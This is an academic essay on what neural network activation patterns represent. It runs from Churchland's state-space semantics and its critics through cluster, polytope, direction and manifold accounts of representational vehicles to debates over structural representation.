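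Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, added that nothing in the theory settles which dimensions to use. One could locate apples in a space of colours, since typical apples are red, or locate red in a space of fruits. They also found it unclear what gives a dimension its meaning. If the meaning comes from the dimension's position in a further space, a regress begins. If it comes from causal relations to the world, a dimension stands for redness because red things affect it. But Fodor and Lepore saw no reason why the concept of a dog could not then get its content from dogs in the same way, regardless of its position in the space.

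Fodor and Lepore argue that a defender of Churchland cannot settle for similar concepts instead of identical ones, because similarity cannot replace identity in a theory of meaning. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but it does not make "Nixon is dead" true. Similarity is also not enough to explain behaviour. Someone who wants a diamond has a reason to go to a shop they believe sells diamonds, but not to one they believe sells only imitations, however good the imitations are. Things that are similar in one respect may differ in another, and the explanation may depend on the difference.

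Shea thinks this part of their paper rests on a more basic claim, that contents cannot be similar unless they could be identical. He accepts the claim but denies that it undermines Churchland's theory. Two networks with the same starting weights, trained on the same samples in the same order, would have perfectly correlated distances, so the theory does define identity of content. Identity rarely occurs, which is why the theory's defenders wanted a measure of similarity. This seems a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't help with the diamonds, because a correlation of 0.9 between two networks does not determine what would make either network's representation correct.

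The remaining objection is about spaces with different numbers of dimensions. Suppose you know how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska then has a position on a dimension that my space lacks, and Fodor and Lepore say the theory does not define how similar our concepts are. Ignoring the extra dimension does not solve the problem. Two people might agree completely about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, while one also believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. Their concepts of a rock match on every shared dimension, but it would be odd to call them much the same.

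### Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, agreed that contents depend on their relations to one another but argued that they can still be compared. They proposed measuring the distances between activation vectors within each network and correlating the two sets of distances, as researchers now do in representational similarity analysis (RSA).

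To try it out, they trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. For each sample they had measurements of light across the visible spectrum, of which they used 12. They then presented the same samples in four encodings, which they compared to the different senses of different species:

- The real encoding gave each of the 12 measurements to one input unit, as a number between 0 and 1.
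- The binary encoding wrote each measurement as an eight-digit binary number, which took 96 input units.
- The Gaussian encoding spread each measurement over five units, and the units closest to its value responded most.
- The sequential encoding ignored the measurements. It numbered the samples from 001 to 627 and gave each digit to one unit.

The sequential numbers partly reflected colour, because the samples were listed by colour, with the first 115 being reds and the next 120 yellows. But they were a poor guide to it. Sample 245 was as close to sample 345 as to sample 244, because each differed from it by one step in a single digit.

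Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units on each encoding, starting each network from different random weights. They recorded each network's hidden vectors for all the samples, measured the distances between those vectors, and correlated the distances for every pair of networks. The correlations between networks trained on the same encoding were all above 0.87. The table compares the encodings with one another, before and after the hidden layer.

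| Encodings compared | Correlation between input distances | Correlation between hidden-layer distances |
|---|---|---|
| Real and Gaussian | nearly 1 | above 0.8 |
| Binary and real, binary and Gaussian | about 0.6 | above 0.8 |
| Sequential and any other | almost none | somewhat lower |

The researchers had expected the input encodings, in which greens were scattered among other colours, to have little in common, so the middle column surprised them. The real and Gaussian encodings had almost the same arrangement of points, so the agreement between those networks is hardly evidence that different senses can lead to the same concepts. The binary encoding is a better test because the correlation rose from about 0.6 at the input to more than 0.8 in the hidden layer. The sequential encoding, the only one with a really different arrangement, gave the weakest agreement.

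In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using all 61 of the original measurements for the real encoding and a modified sequential encoding. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each encoding. Ten further networks per encoding, all with five hidden units but different starting weights, were correlated about as closely. The correlation between networks with different encodings was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely reason. That may be right, but the networks within each encoding had already settled on very similar arrangements, so more training could have raised the correlation between encodings only by moving at least one group away from its shared arrangement.

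The second experiment also helps with the worry about correlated inputs. For the real encoding, distances in the hidden layer had an average correlation of 0.23 with distances between the inputs. If the arrangement of the inputs were all that two such networks shared, we would expect a correlation between them of roughly 0.23 × 0.23, or 0.05. The networks therefore did more than pass on a shared arrangement. The similarity of the inputs weakens the claim about different senses much more than the claim that separate networks reach similar arrangements.

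The networks also shared their targets, which could explain much of the agreement. Training taught all of them the same five categories. Suppose that two networks each pack the samples of a colour into a single tight cluster, but arrange the five clusters in unrelated ways. Set the distances within clusters to 0 and the average distance between clusters to 1. The expected correlation is then approximately

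$$r = \frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p) + (1-p)s^2}$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs that have the same colour and $s$ is how much the distances between clusters vary (their standard deviation). With five colours of equal size, $p$ is about 0.2. If $s$ is also 0.2, the correlation is 0.83. So a score above 0.8 might mean only that two networks put the same samples together, and not that they agree, for example, that purple is closer to blue than to yellow.

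Townsend found such a case after repeating the colour experiments with consistent results. He trained networks to recognise people from two sets of photographs, one of ten people and one of 15. For networks with five to 25 hidden units, the correlation over all the photographs averaged 0.83 for one set and 0.74 for the other. But when he averaged the vectors for each person and compared only the distances between these prototypes, the correlation was 0.07 for both sets. Each network kept photographs of the same person together, but the arrangement of people in one network was almost unrelated to the arrangement in another. For networks with 80 hidden units, the prototype correlations were much higher, at 0.81 and 0.82. The results for the small networks are a problem for Churchland in particular, because he took the relations between prototypes to reflect how similar the categories are.

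Later writers often cite Laakso and Cottrell's longer 2000 paper on the colour networks instead of their 1998 one. Townsend cites the 2000 paper for correlations above 0.9 within an encoding, whereas Shea describes its measure as a comparison of rank orders. The two papers' figures should not be mixed.

### Which objections do the experiments answer?

The argument that dimensions must have the same meaning fails against the revised theory, because distances between points do not depend on what the axes stand for, or on whether they stand for anything. This follows from the geometry alone, but Laakso and Cottrell's experiment also showed that networks of different sizes develop similar distances in practice.

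Fodor and Lepore were not persuaded. They accused Churchland of confusing neural space, in which each dimension is a neuron or unit, with semantic space, in which each dimension is a property that a thinker attributes to things. They said that Laakso and Cottrell had addressed how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, while the question was how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts. They also doubted the answer about brain states. In a small brain, a pattern of activity might have the function of making the animal flee. In a larger brain that contains the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, the pattern might do something else, or nothing.

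Shea thinks they are still treating each hidden unit as a dimension of meaning, as the early theory did. Without that assumption, an extra unit does not have to add an extra property, and a network with three hidden units can draw the same distinctions as one with ten. He concedes that Churchland invited the misreading by writing in 1998 that he stood by his earlier responses.

Shea seems to be right about the number of units. But the Nebraska case depends on two people having learned different things, not on how many units they have. The colour networks all learned the same five categories from the same samples, so the experiments don't answer that objection. The example of the fleeing animal also has some force, because it concerns use. Two hidden layers could have the same distances between activation patterns while the layers after them respond to different parts of the arrangement, and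 Laakso and Cottrell measured only the distances. Their networks did produce the same five outputs, though, which makes a large difference in use less likely.

The objection about causal relations also still applies, since Churchland's revised theory explicitly relies on them. If causes in the environment determine what a point represents, he needs to explain what its position adds. One possible answer is that position determines which points count as the same vehicle, and causes determine what that vehicle represents. Shea gives this answer in his own theory, which assigns content to clusters of points.

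Prinz (2012), in *Empiricism and State Space Semantics*, thinks that both sides declared victory too early. In his view, Churchland answered some of the objections and could escape others by accepting an extreme form of empiricism about concepts. Fodor and Lepore had mentioned this option themselves, because there is a principled choice of dimensions if all of them are sensory properties, but they considered it hopeless. Prinz argues that it is more workable than it looks, but that it would create new problems for state-space semantics.

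### The same contents in a different arrangement

In *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (2003), the philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón argues that Churchland cannot use Laakso and Cottrell's networks to solve what Fodor and Lepore call the problem of collateral information. Collateral information is whatever a person knows about a thing beyond what it takes to have the concept, and it differs between people who have learned different things.

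Shea reports the objection that two networks can have points with the same contents in different arrangements, so a low correlation between their distances would wrongly suggest that their contents differ. For example, two networks might both sort pictures of cats, dogs and cars without error. One was trained mostly on pictures of pets indoors and vehicles on roads, and its cat cluster lies close to its dog cluster. The other was trained mostly on pictures of cats asleep on parked cars, and its cat cluster lies close to its car cluster. In both networks, pictures of cats form a cluster that leads to the output "cat", so there is a good case that both represent cats, but the distances between clusters would be very different. Calvo Garzón adds that networks trained on different samples, or on the same samples in a different order, would almost certainly have different arrangements.

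Laakso and Cottrell's own results suggest that this is too strong for small changes. Their networks agreed closely despite having different starting weights, and even when the order of the samples was also shuffled in every round of training, as in the second experiment. Nobody in the debate tested a large difference in what the networks had learned. Networks trained on the same task can also reach quite different arrangements, as in work from 2000 by Dawson and colleagues that Shea mentions.

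Current systems usually differ in their training. The Blog of the APA argues that Churchland's theory applies to large language models much as it did to the networks of the 1980s, because both consist of layers of units joined by weighted connections. It suggests that large language models form maps of the patterns in human language, and through these of the world that people write about. If so, two models trained on different collections of text are like the two people who know different things about Nebraska, and the colour networks offer little guidance about whether the models' concepts match.

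Shea replies to Calvo Garzón that matching distances are sufficient for shared content in the networks Laakso and Cottrell compared, but not necessary. Laakso and Cottrell compared only networks that give the same outputs for the same set of samples. If two such networks also group the samples in the same way, Shea argues, nothing remains that could give their clusters different contents. But the two networks with different arrangements of cats, dogs and cars can still share all three contents, because the distance from one cluster to another is not part of what either cluster represents. He makes a related point in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, where he says that representations of colours or faces in a high-dimensional space need not be structural representations, which represent by means of the relations between them.

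Townsend's small face networks show what accepting this reply would mean. Each network grouped photographs of the same person together, and the networks gave nearly the same answers. By Shea's standard, they probably shared their contents, as the high overall correlation correctly suggested. By Churchland's standard, they represented the similarities between people in almost unrelated ways. Both verdicts are consistent with the same distances, so to choose between them we need to know whether content belongs to the clusters or to their arrangement.

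## Which patterns of activity carry the content?

Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, argues that content belongs to the clusters. He had worked out the details of this view in his thesis four years earlier, as an alternative to interpreting each unit separately.

### The case against reading unit by unit

On the microfeatural assumption, each unit stands for whatever the inputs that activate it have in common. Researchers can always find such a property, which Shea considers a serious flaw. In an untrained network with random weights, each unit will still respond more strongly to some inputs than to others, and those inputs will share some disjunctive property. The assumption therefore implies that a network that has learned nothing has content. A defender could reply that units acquire content only through training, so the objection is not decisive.

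Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* adds an example from Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks. In the binary encoding, each input unit holds one digit of a number, and that digit makes sense only as part of the full number. This is more convincing for the last digit than for the first, which by itself shows whether the measurement is in the upper half of the range. All the units carry information both before and after training. On this view, training turns that information into representation by organising patterns across many units.

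Shea sets four requirements for a better candidate. A description of the vehicles should leave out the exact weights and activation values, which differ from one network to the next. It should still capture something about the mechanism the network uses for its task. Other networks trained on the same task should be able to have the same vehicles. Finally, the vehicles should help explain how a network gives correct answers for inputs outside its training set.

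### Finding clusters

To find the clusters, a researcher presents the training inputs again after training and records the hidden vector for each input the network classifies correctly. Vectors that are close to one another and far from the rest form a cluster. "Close" is relative to the overall spread of the vectors, so the method doesn't need a single scale for all networks.

Closeness matters because each unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of the hidden values, and two nearby vectors produce similar sums. Shea infers that only closeness guarantees that the next layer will respond similarly to two inputs, whatever its weights.

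In the modest version of his proposal, the basic vehicles are the vectors at the centres of the clusters, and every other pattern is a mixture of these. The radical version ignores differences within a cluster, much as engineers ignore the exact voltage in a computer's wires. In his example, anything up to 1.4 volts counts as a 0 and anything higher as a 1. He concedes that the comparison is inexact, because later layers may respond to where a pattern lies within its cluster. If they do, there must be finer vehicles inside the larger ones.

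Clusters can also contain smaller clusters. In 1990, Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict the next word in a text, and its hidden layer separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and words for humans from words for animals.

Clusters in real networks are often untidy. In Townsend's colour networks, the points tended to collect at the edges and corners of activation space, and neighbouring groups were not always clearly separated. He also points out that a network processes individual vectors, never a whole cluster, but he thinks we can address this worry by giving every vector in a cluster the same content.

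### When a cluster has content

Shea ascribes content to clusters only if four conditions hold:

- The network correctly classifies some inputs whose encodings differ from all those in the training set.
- These new inputs fall into the same hidden clusters as training inputs.
- They do so because they share some property with those training inputs.
- That property is relevant to the network's task.

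The reasoning behind the conditions is that a new input has an encoding the network has never received, so a list of past encodings can't explain a correct answer. The new input and earlier ones must instead share a property of the things they encode. If inputs with that property end up in one cluster, and the cluster leads to the right output, we can explain the correct answer by saying that the cluster represents the property.

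His rule for content follows from this. Activity in a cluster represents that the current input has the property that inputs in that cluster share and that distinguishes them from inputs in other clusters. The property must also be causally or constitutively relevant to what the outputs represent. For example, being an animal is constitutively relevant to being a cat because it is part of what being a cat is.

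Network 1, the invented layer with two units, puts cat at (1, 0), dog at (1, 1), car at (5, 0) and lorry at (5, 1). Suppose that these are averages over many photographs, and that four output units stand for the four kinds of object. The animals form one cluster and the vehicles another, so by the rule the first cluster represents that the thing in the photograph is an animal. A new photograph of a cat produces the vector (1.2, 0.1). This vector falls in the animal cluster because the photograph shows an animal, so the hidden layer has represented the photograph correctly, and the output layer answers "cat".

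Next, someone shows the network a car with a furry cover, which produces the vector (1.3, 0.1). This point lies among the points for animals, so the hidden layer represents the car as an animal, and the network answers "cat". The mistake does not change the cluster's content to *animal or furry car*, because the training inputs that the network classified correctly fix the content, and none of them was a furry car.

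Errors can occur in the hidden layer without errors in the output, and vice versa. A network might put an input in the wrong cluster and still give the right answer by luck, or correctly represent a cat as an animal and then label it a dog.

The conditions give an odd result in a well-known story about tanks. Researchers trained a network to pick out photographs that contained camouflaged tanks, but it failed completely on a new batch. The original photographs with tanks had all been taken in the morning and those without in the afternoon, and the network had learned the difference in light. The researchers never published the experiment, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. Shea's explanation is that the network was sensitive to the wrong property. But by his rule its clusters can't represent the light, because the light has nothing to do with whether something is a tank,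 and they can't represent tanks, because the network doesn't generalise. So they seem to have no content, although it seems natural to say that the network represented the light and relied on it. This is a limitation because people who inspect trained networks are often looking for this sort of shortcut.

### Borrowed content and natural properties

Hidden clusters get their content from the outputs, and the outputs get theirs from the person who trained the network. The method for finding clusters also depends on that person, because it uses only correctly classified inputs and someone has to decide what is correct. Shea accepts this, and suggests that in animals evolution could supply the purposes that a designer supplies for an artificial network. According to Townsend, the 2007 paper is meant to establish which contents to ascribe to clusters, not what gives them those contents.

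Under this rule, the contents can change while the network stays the same. If a new owner read the outputs for cats and dogs as "needs feeding" and those for cars and lorries as "needs fuel", the hidden clusters would presumably represent something different too. The rule also excludes little when the task is very broad, such as predicting the next word of a text, because almost any fact about the text, or about what it describes, can be relevant.

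The rule also needs a restriction on what counts as a property. Suppose one cluster contains only red samples and another only blue ones. Everything in the first shares the property of being *red, blue, green or yellow*, and everything in the second shares a different property, being *red, blue, green or purple*. We could reject both properties because each also applies to the other cluster, but that would not rule out *red or made of cheese* for the first cluster. Shea therefore allows only natural properties, roughly those that figure in laws of nature, and leaves the question of which properties are natural to metaphysics.

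That division of labour seems fair, since other theories of content need similar help. But the rule does not help us choose between natural properties that occur together. Being an animal, being alive and having eyes are all common to cats and dogs, absent from cars and lorries, and relevant to whether something is a cat. The rule gives no reason to prefer one of them as the content of the animal cluster.

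### When distance and use come apart

The argument from closeness is also weaker than it looks. If the task were instead to tell small objects from large ones, a single output unit could do it using the same four points of Network 1. It would multiply the first hidden value by 0 and the second by 20, then subtract 10. The total would be −10 for cat and car, and +10 for dog and lorry.

The network gives the same answer for cat and car, which are 4 apart, and opposite answers for cat and dog, which are only 1 apart. The obvious clusters are still animals and vehicles, but that distinction has no effect on the output. By Shea's conditions these clusters would have no content, and a researcher who looked only for clusters would miss the distinction that the network uses.

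He saw the difficulty and proposed "processing topography analysis", which measures distances in the hidden layer by how much difference they make to the next layer. In the example, this would group cat with car and dog with lorry. He presents it as an optional refinement to his theory, but if content depends on use, some correction of this kind is essential.

### Regions defined by the output

Azhar (2014), in *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, makes the next layer part of the definition. The vehicles are polytopes, regions of activation space with flat boundaries. Townsend illustrates the idea with two hidden units, whose values are $h_1$ and $h_2$, and one output unit:

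$$y = \tanh(2h_1 + 3h_2 + 0.3)$$

Tanh squeezes the total into a value between −1 and 1. If the network gives one answer when $y$ is below 0 and another when it is above, the boundary between them is the straight line $2h_1 + 3h_2 + 0.3 = 0$. In a layer with more units, the boundary is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a flat surface. Several output units give several boundaries, which together divide the space into smaller regions.

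This removes any doubt about where one vehicle ends and the next begins. To decide what a region represents, Azhar uses mutual information. Each pairing of an input class $x$ with a region $y$ contributes

$$p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

to the total, and a region's content is the class with the largest contribution. Suppose that there are five triangles and five circles, all equally likely, and that one circle falls on the triangles' side of the boundary. For that region, triangles contribute 0.37 bits and circles −0.16, so the region represents triangles and the stray circle is an error.

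The winning class need not make up most of the inputs in a region. If one input in ten is a fire overall, but one in five is a fire within some region, then that region represents fire even though most of its activity is a false alarm. That seems right for something that works like a smoke alarm.

Azhar also claims to solve the disjunction problem. In the example, the content can't widen to *triangle or circle*, but this is partly because the researcher listed the possible contents in advance. Azhar's method is also less suited than Shea's to groupings that no output unit stands for. Shea cites a network from 1989 that Geoffrey Hinton trained to answer questions about family relationships. Its hidden layer became sensitive to people's age and nationality, although nobody had included these in the training data. This is a better example of such groupings than NETtalk, whose outputs already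 marked vowel height.

A later proposal defines polytopes by the state of the units instead of by the final answer. Many current networks use units that output 0 when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Within a region where the same units are on, the network computes a single linear function. But 80 such units have about $10^{24}$ possible combinations, so most will never occur and researchers have to group those that do. *Interpreting neural networks through the polytope lens* groups them by clustering, on the grounds that a small region of activation space has one meaning. Clustering brings back the problem of deciding which points belong together.

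### Directions

Williams and colleagues regard the work of Shea and Azhar as a forerunner of the current debate over the linear representation hypothesis. In its usual form, the hypothesis says that the vehicles are directions in activation space. An activation vector is then a sum,

$$\mathbf{x} = a_1\mathbf{w}_1 + a_2\mathbf{w}_2 + \dots$$

where each $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a fixed direction for one property and $a_i$ is how strongly that property is present. In Network 1, the direction (1, 0) would carry the difference between animals and vehicles, and (0, 1) the difference in size.

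Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from the AI company's interpretability team, separates two claims that earlier definitions treated as one. The first is that each feature has only one dimension. The second is that features behave linearly: adding vectors combines their features, and lengthening a vector makes its feature more intense without changing what the feature means. Chris Olah, who wrote the note on this topic, considers the second claim much deeper.

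Directions handle combinations of properties better than clusters do. Ten independent yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations, which might need 1,024 clusters but only ten directions. Suppose Network 1 was trained on small animals, large animals and small vehicles, but no large vehicles. It would have no cluster for large vehicles, but a later unit could still determine a lorry's kind from the first axis and its size from the second.

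Shea notes that some clusters may be sums of others, in which case the basic vehicles are a smaller set of components. He predicts that if researchers removed the component for *docile* from every hidden vector, the network would treat a hairy, docile pet as it previously treated other hairy pets. These components are very close to directions. The main difference is that he wants most of them to line up with clusters of actual inputs, because many different sets of axes describe the same points equally well.

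### Continuous variables and curves

Clusters are a poor fit for continuous variables. A network that estimates temperature might produce hidden vectors spread evenly along a line. There would be no natural place to divide them, and if they all counted as one cluster, its content would be the same for hot and cold. The modest version of the cluster theory could treat each vector as a mixture of two vectors at the ends of the line, which in effect turns the line into a direction.

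Mixing two points on a curve does not generally give another point on the curve. If the points form a ring, for example, an equal mixture of two opposite points lies at the centre, where the network's activity may never fall. A line or ring is a simple manifold, a continuous set of points that may bend through many dimensions.

Manifolds are compatible with Olah's second claim, that features behave linearly. Each point on the manifold lies on a ray from the origin. Moving outwards along the ray makes the feature more intense, while turning towards another ray changes its meaning. A linear probe for any one of those meanings can therefore find a direction even when the feature has several dimensions, so the probe's success is not evidence that the feature is one-dimensional.

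It is harder to tell a manifold from a collection of separate directions that happen to form a ring. Anthropic suggests checking whether the representation of "midnight on Tuesday" falls between those of Tuesday and Wednesday. If it does, that would be some evidence that the representation is continuous. In the same note, Anthropic warns against dismissing small variations as noise, because neighbouring points on a manifold are nearly parallel and a network may bend the manifold into extra dimensions to keep them distinct.

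The proposals differ on which activation vectors have the same content and on when two networks have the same content. For directions and manifolds, the right-hand column gives what the proposals seem to imply.

| Vehicle | Two vectors share a content if | Two networks share a content if |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | they fall in the same cluster | each has a cluster for the same task-relevant property |
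| Region defined by the output | no boundary separates them | each has a region whose most informative class is the same |
| Direction | they extend equally far along it | each has a direction for the same property |
| Manifold | they lie on the same ray | the same things occupy matching places on both manifolds |

In Network 1, for example, if the vehicles of content are the two large clusters, cat and dog share the content *animal* and the clusters don't distinguish them. If the vehicles are directions, the network represents cat and dog as the same kind of thing but different in size.

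Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without calling only one level real, and the best choice depends on what they want to explain. This view could reconcile clusters with directions, since a network might use both coarse groupings and finer differences within them. It helps less when two proposals have conflicting implications about whether a particular vector is a mistake.

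### Tests on colour networks

Townsend compared the proposals using 660 small networks that classified colours from measurements of reflected light. He trained three groups on Laakso and Cottrell's 627 samples, one to identify hue, one lightness and one saturation. He trained three more groups on the same tasks using 1,269 samples with finer measurements and ten hues instead of five. The networks had two to 25 hidden units.

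If only clusters or decision regions carried the content, the rest of the arrangement could vary freely from network to network. He therefore correlated distances across networks at three levels. The table gives the average correlations, with the smaller set of samples first.

| Task | All samples | Category averages | Samples within a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.92, 0.97 | 0.66, 0.60 |
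| Lightness | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.60, 0.48 |
| Saturation | 0.81, 0.78 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.81, 0.77 |

Networks trained on different tasks with the same samples agreed much less, with correlations from 0.07 to 0.57. The arrangement therefore depended on the task as well as the inputs.

He also compared the category averages with the Munsell system, which arranges colours according to human judgements, placing hues around a circle and lightness and saturation along straight lines. The correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.97, although the training targets contained only category labels, which did not specify how similar the categories were.

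Some of this agreement comes from the inputs. Distances between the category averages of the raw measurements correlated at 0.76 to 0.88 with the distances in the hidden layer. If two networks had only this in common, we would expect them to correlate at roughly 0.6 to 0.8. The circle of five hues is also easy to match, because it has only two different distances, one between neighbours and one between non-neighbours. The circle of ten hues has five different distances, so its correlation of 0.97 is better evidence.

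The agreement within categories is harder to explain away. The same calculation predicts correlations of about 0.1 to 0.4, but the actual ones were 0.48 to 0.81. For example, the networks arranged different reds consistently, even though the correct answer was the same for every red.

Townsend concludes that the results support Churchland and contradict Shea's claim that relations between clusters are not important. But Shea's claim is about what gives a cluster its content, so he could accept all the correlations and still deny that the relations represent anything. Townsend himself says that the networks do not explicitly use these relations, which he calls "unexploited content", a term from the philosopher Robert Cummins. If content requires use, the relations do not yet count as content. To show that they do, researchers would need a network whose later layers respond to how close red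 is to yellow, not just to which of the two is present.

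## Is a resemblance of structure enough for representation?

Townsend's networks arranged colours much as people do, but nothing in them is known to have used the arrangement. If maps represent land by sharing its structure, perhaps these networks represented the similarities between colours even if nothing in them used the arrangement. Philosophers discuss such cases as structural representation, and they disagree about how much a match of structure contributes to content.

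### Second-order resemblance

A drawing of a square resembles a square directly, since both have four corners, but the activity that a square produces in a brain or a network has no corners. In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that the relations among internal states resemble the relations among the things they stand for. The internal state for a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a taste. They called this second-order isomorphism, and later writers often speak of second-order resemblance. In 1998, the cognitive scientist Shimon Edelman summarized the idea as "representation is representation of similarities."

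Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a formal definition, which comes from Shea. Take a set of vehicles $v_1, v_2, \dots$ with a relation $V$ between them, and a set of things in the world with a relation $H$ between them. There is a structural correspondence if some function $f$ maps the vehicles onto the things so that, for every $i$ and $j$,

$$V(v_i, v_j) \leftrightarrow H(f(v_i), f(v_j))$$

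Two vehicles stand in relation $V$ exactly when the things the function maps them to stand in relation $H$. The function may map several vehicles to the same thing, as when different photographs of one cat produce different vectors.

Network 1 puts cat at (1, 0), dog at (1, 1), car at (5, 0) and lorry at (5, 1). Let $f$ map each vector to the object that produces it. Let $V$ hold between vectors less than 2 apart, and let $H$ hold between objects of the same kind, animal or vehicle. The vectors for cat and dog are 1 apart, as are those for car and lorry, and every other pair is at least 4 apart. So $V$ holds between two vectors exactly when $H$ holds between the objects $f$ maps them to. If the vector for dog were at (4, 1) instead, the correspondence would fail, because dog would be 3.2 from cat and only 1 from lorry.

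### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised the main difficulty in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know the structure of the physical world but not its intrinsic qualities. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about the world except how many things it contains, because any collection with enough members can be given any structure.

His reply depends on counting any set of ordered pairs, however arbitrary, as a relation. Suppose we want the four vectors of Network 1 to match the order in which four kings reigned. We assign each vector to a different king at random, and define $V$ as the set of all pairs in which the first vector's king reigned before the second's. The vectors now match the order of succession perfectly, because we defined $V$ so that they would. Four vectors form 16 ordered pairs, which gives $2^{16}$, or 65,536, possible relations.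 Whatever relation holds between four kings, or any other four things, one of these matches it exactly, and the same would be true if we used four pebbles instead of the vectors.

Researchers who use a dissimilarity matrix have a partial answer. They choose the distance $V$ in advance, and each vector corresponds to the input that produced it. A match can fail under these restrictions, as it did when the template for size scored −0.47 on Network 1.

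The strength of this answer depends on the restrictions. Suppose researchers may weight and mix the units before they measure distances, choosing whatever transformation makes the template fit best. There are three ways to sort the four objects into two pairs: by kind, by size, or with cat beside lorry and dog beside car. Researchers can make Network 1 group the objects by size if they give the second unit a large weight. But no weighting or mixing will produce the third grouping, because the four points always form a parallelogram with those pairs at opposite corners, and the two diagonals of a parallelogram can't both be shorter than its sides.

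A wide layer does not limit the possible matches in this way. If the four vectors come from a layer with 80 units and don't all lie in one plane, some linear transformation will move them into any arrangement, including the third one. The same holds for $n$ inputs whenever the layer has at least $n - 1$ units and the vectors vary independently. Newman's condition that there be enough things becomes the condition that there be enough units. So when researchers obtain a match by fitting the distances, it is informative only if it also holds for inputs they left out of the fitting.

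### Resemblance has no direction

A structural match is not enough for representation, even if nobody contrived it. Resemblance is symmetric, so the four objects match the structure of the four vectors as well as the vectors match that of the objects, but a parked lorry does not represent the vector (5, 1). Networks 1 and 2 have identical distances, but neither represents the other.

Resemblance also comes in degrees, which makes error hard to explain. The philosophers Segundo-Ortin and Hutto point out in *Similarity-Based Cognition* that a map of Sydney may match the layout of New York to some degree. If a map represented whatever it matched best, a bad enough map of Sydney would represent somewhere else, and we could never call it a bad map of Sydney.

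Defenders of structural representation therefore need something other than resemblance to determine what the map is a map of. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto describe two proposals. In one, the target is whatever the map is used to deal with. In the other, it depends on what the map was selected for in the past. In both, resemblance then determines how accurately the map represents its target. Few defenders would now say that resemblance is enough by itself, so the remaining question is what kind of use has to be added.

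### Using a correspondence

Shea gave the most detailed answer in 2018, in a theory that allows structure to carry content in only some systems. On his theory, a relation among vehicles represents a relation in the world when three conditions hold. The system's later processing must be systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles. The relation in the world must matter for the tasks the system performs. The match between the two relations must explain how the system succeeds at those tasks.

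These conditions deal with Newman's objection. The pairs of vectors that we matched to the four kings have nothing in common except that we chose them, so no process in the network treats them alike, whereas a distance between vectors can have effects of its own.

Shea's main example is the rat hippocampus, a brain region containing place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular location. This correlation between cells and locations does not make the cells a map. But cells for neighbouring locations also tend to activate one another, and the cells fire in chains that correspond to possible routes, as Shea explains in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*. If the rat picks a short route by picking a short chain, it relies on the correspondence between activation among cells and nearness among places. In that case, one cell's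 activating another represents that the two places are close together.

Shea contrasts this with the dance of the honeybee, in which more waggles mean that the nectar is further away. Similar dances stand for similar distances, a property he calls "organization", borrowing the term from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Organization is useful because a single mechanism can deal with every dance, including dances for distances that never arose while the system was evolving. But the bees respond to one dance at a time and never compare two, so the difference between a dance with three waggles and one with four represents nothing, although each dance represents a distance.

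Artiga shows that much of the argument about structural representation comes from failing to separate a loose definition from a stricter one. Some crickets have cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose that such a cell fires 50 times faster when it is on than when it is off, and that ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of the usual background noise. The ratio of firing rates then corresponds to the ratio of sound frequencies, and this correspondence helps to explain how the cricket escapes. On the loose definition, a correspondence only has to explain how a system uses its individual vehicles successfully, so the detector is a structural representation. On the stricter definition, the system must also use the relation between the vehicles, as a traveller from Paris to Berlin uses the distances between dots on a map. The detector does not meet this definition, because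 nothing in the cricket compares the cell's "on" and "off" states.

Artiga doubts that even the stricter definition gives philosophers what they want, a class of states that clearly represent because they use structure. The added conditions, rather than the structure, might explain why these cases are clear, and the things that meet those conditions might have little else in common. That would be a setback for a general theory of representation. It matters less to someone studying one network. They learn something about how the network works by finding that its later layers use distances, whether or not structural representations form a scientific kind.

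### Which computations are sensitive to distance?

An image classifier usually processes each photograph separately. A cat and a dog produce different activation vectors in a hidden layer, but the next layer never receives the two vectors together. The distance between them is a relation between two separate runs of the network. The classifier is like the honeybee in this respect.

Distance still affects how the next layer responds, because the weighted sums for two vectors $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ can differ only by a limited amount:

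$$|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{y}| \le \|\mathbf{w}\|\,\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\|$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is a unit's list of weights. As Shea argued for clusters, closeness therefore helps to explain why a network generalises, and on Artiga's loose definition this may be enough for structural representation. On the strict definition it isn't, because the next layer responds to where a vector is and not to how far it is from another one. I.e. the arrangement in Townsend's colour networks is organization, and the distance between red and yellow represents nothing.

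Other networks do compare vectors. Suppose a system runs two pictures through Network 1 and answers "same kind" if the resulting vectors are less than 2 apart. It answers correctly for every pair of the four objects. The distance has the same effect whichever pictures produce it, and its correspondence with sameness of kind explains the correct answers, so the case meets Shea's conditions. Some face-recognition systems similarly use the distance between vectors to determine whether two photographs show the same person.

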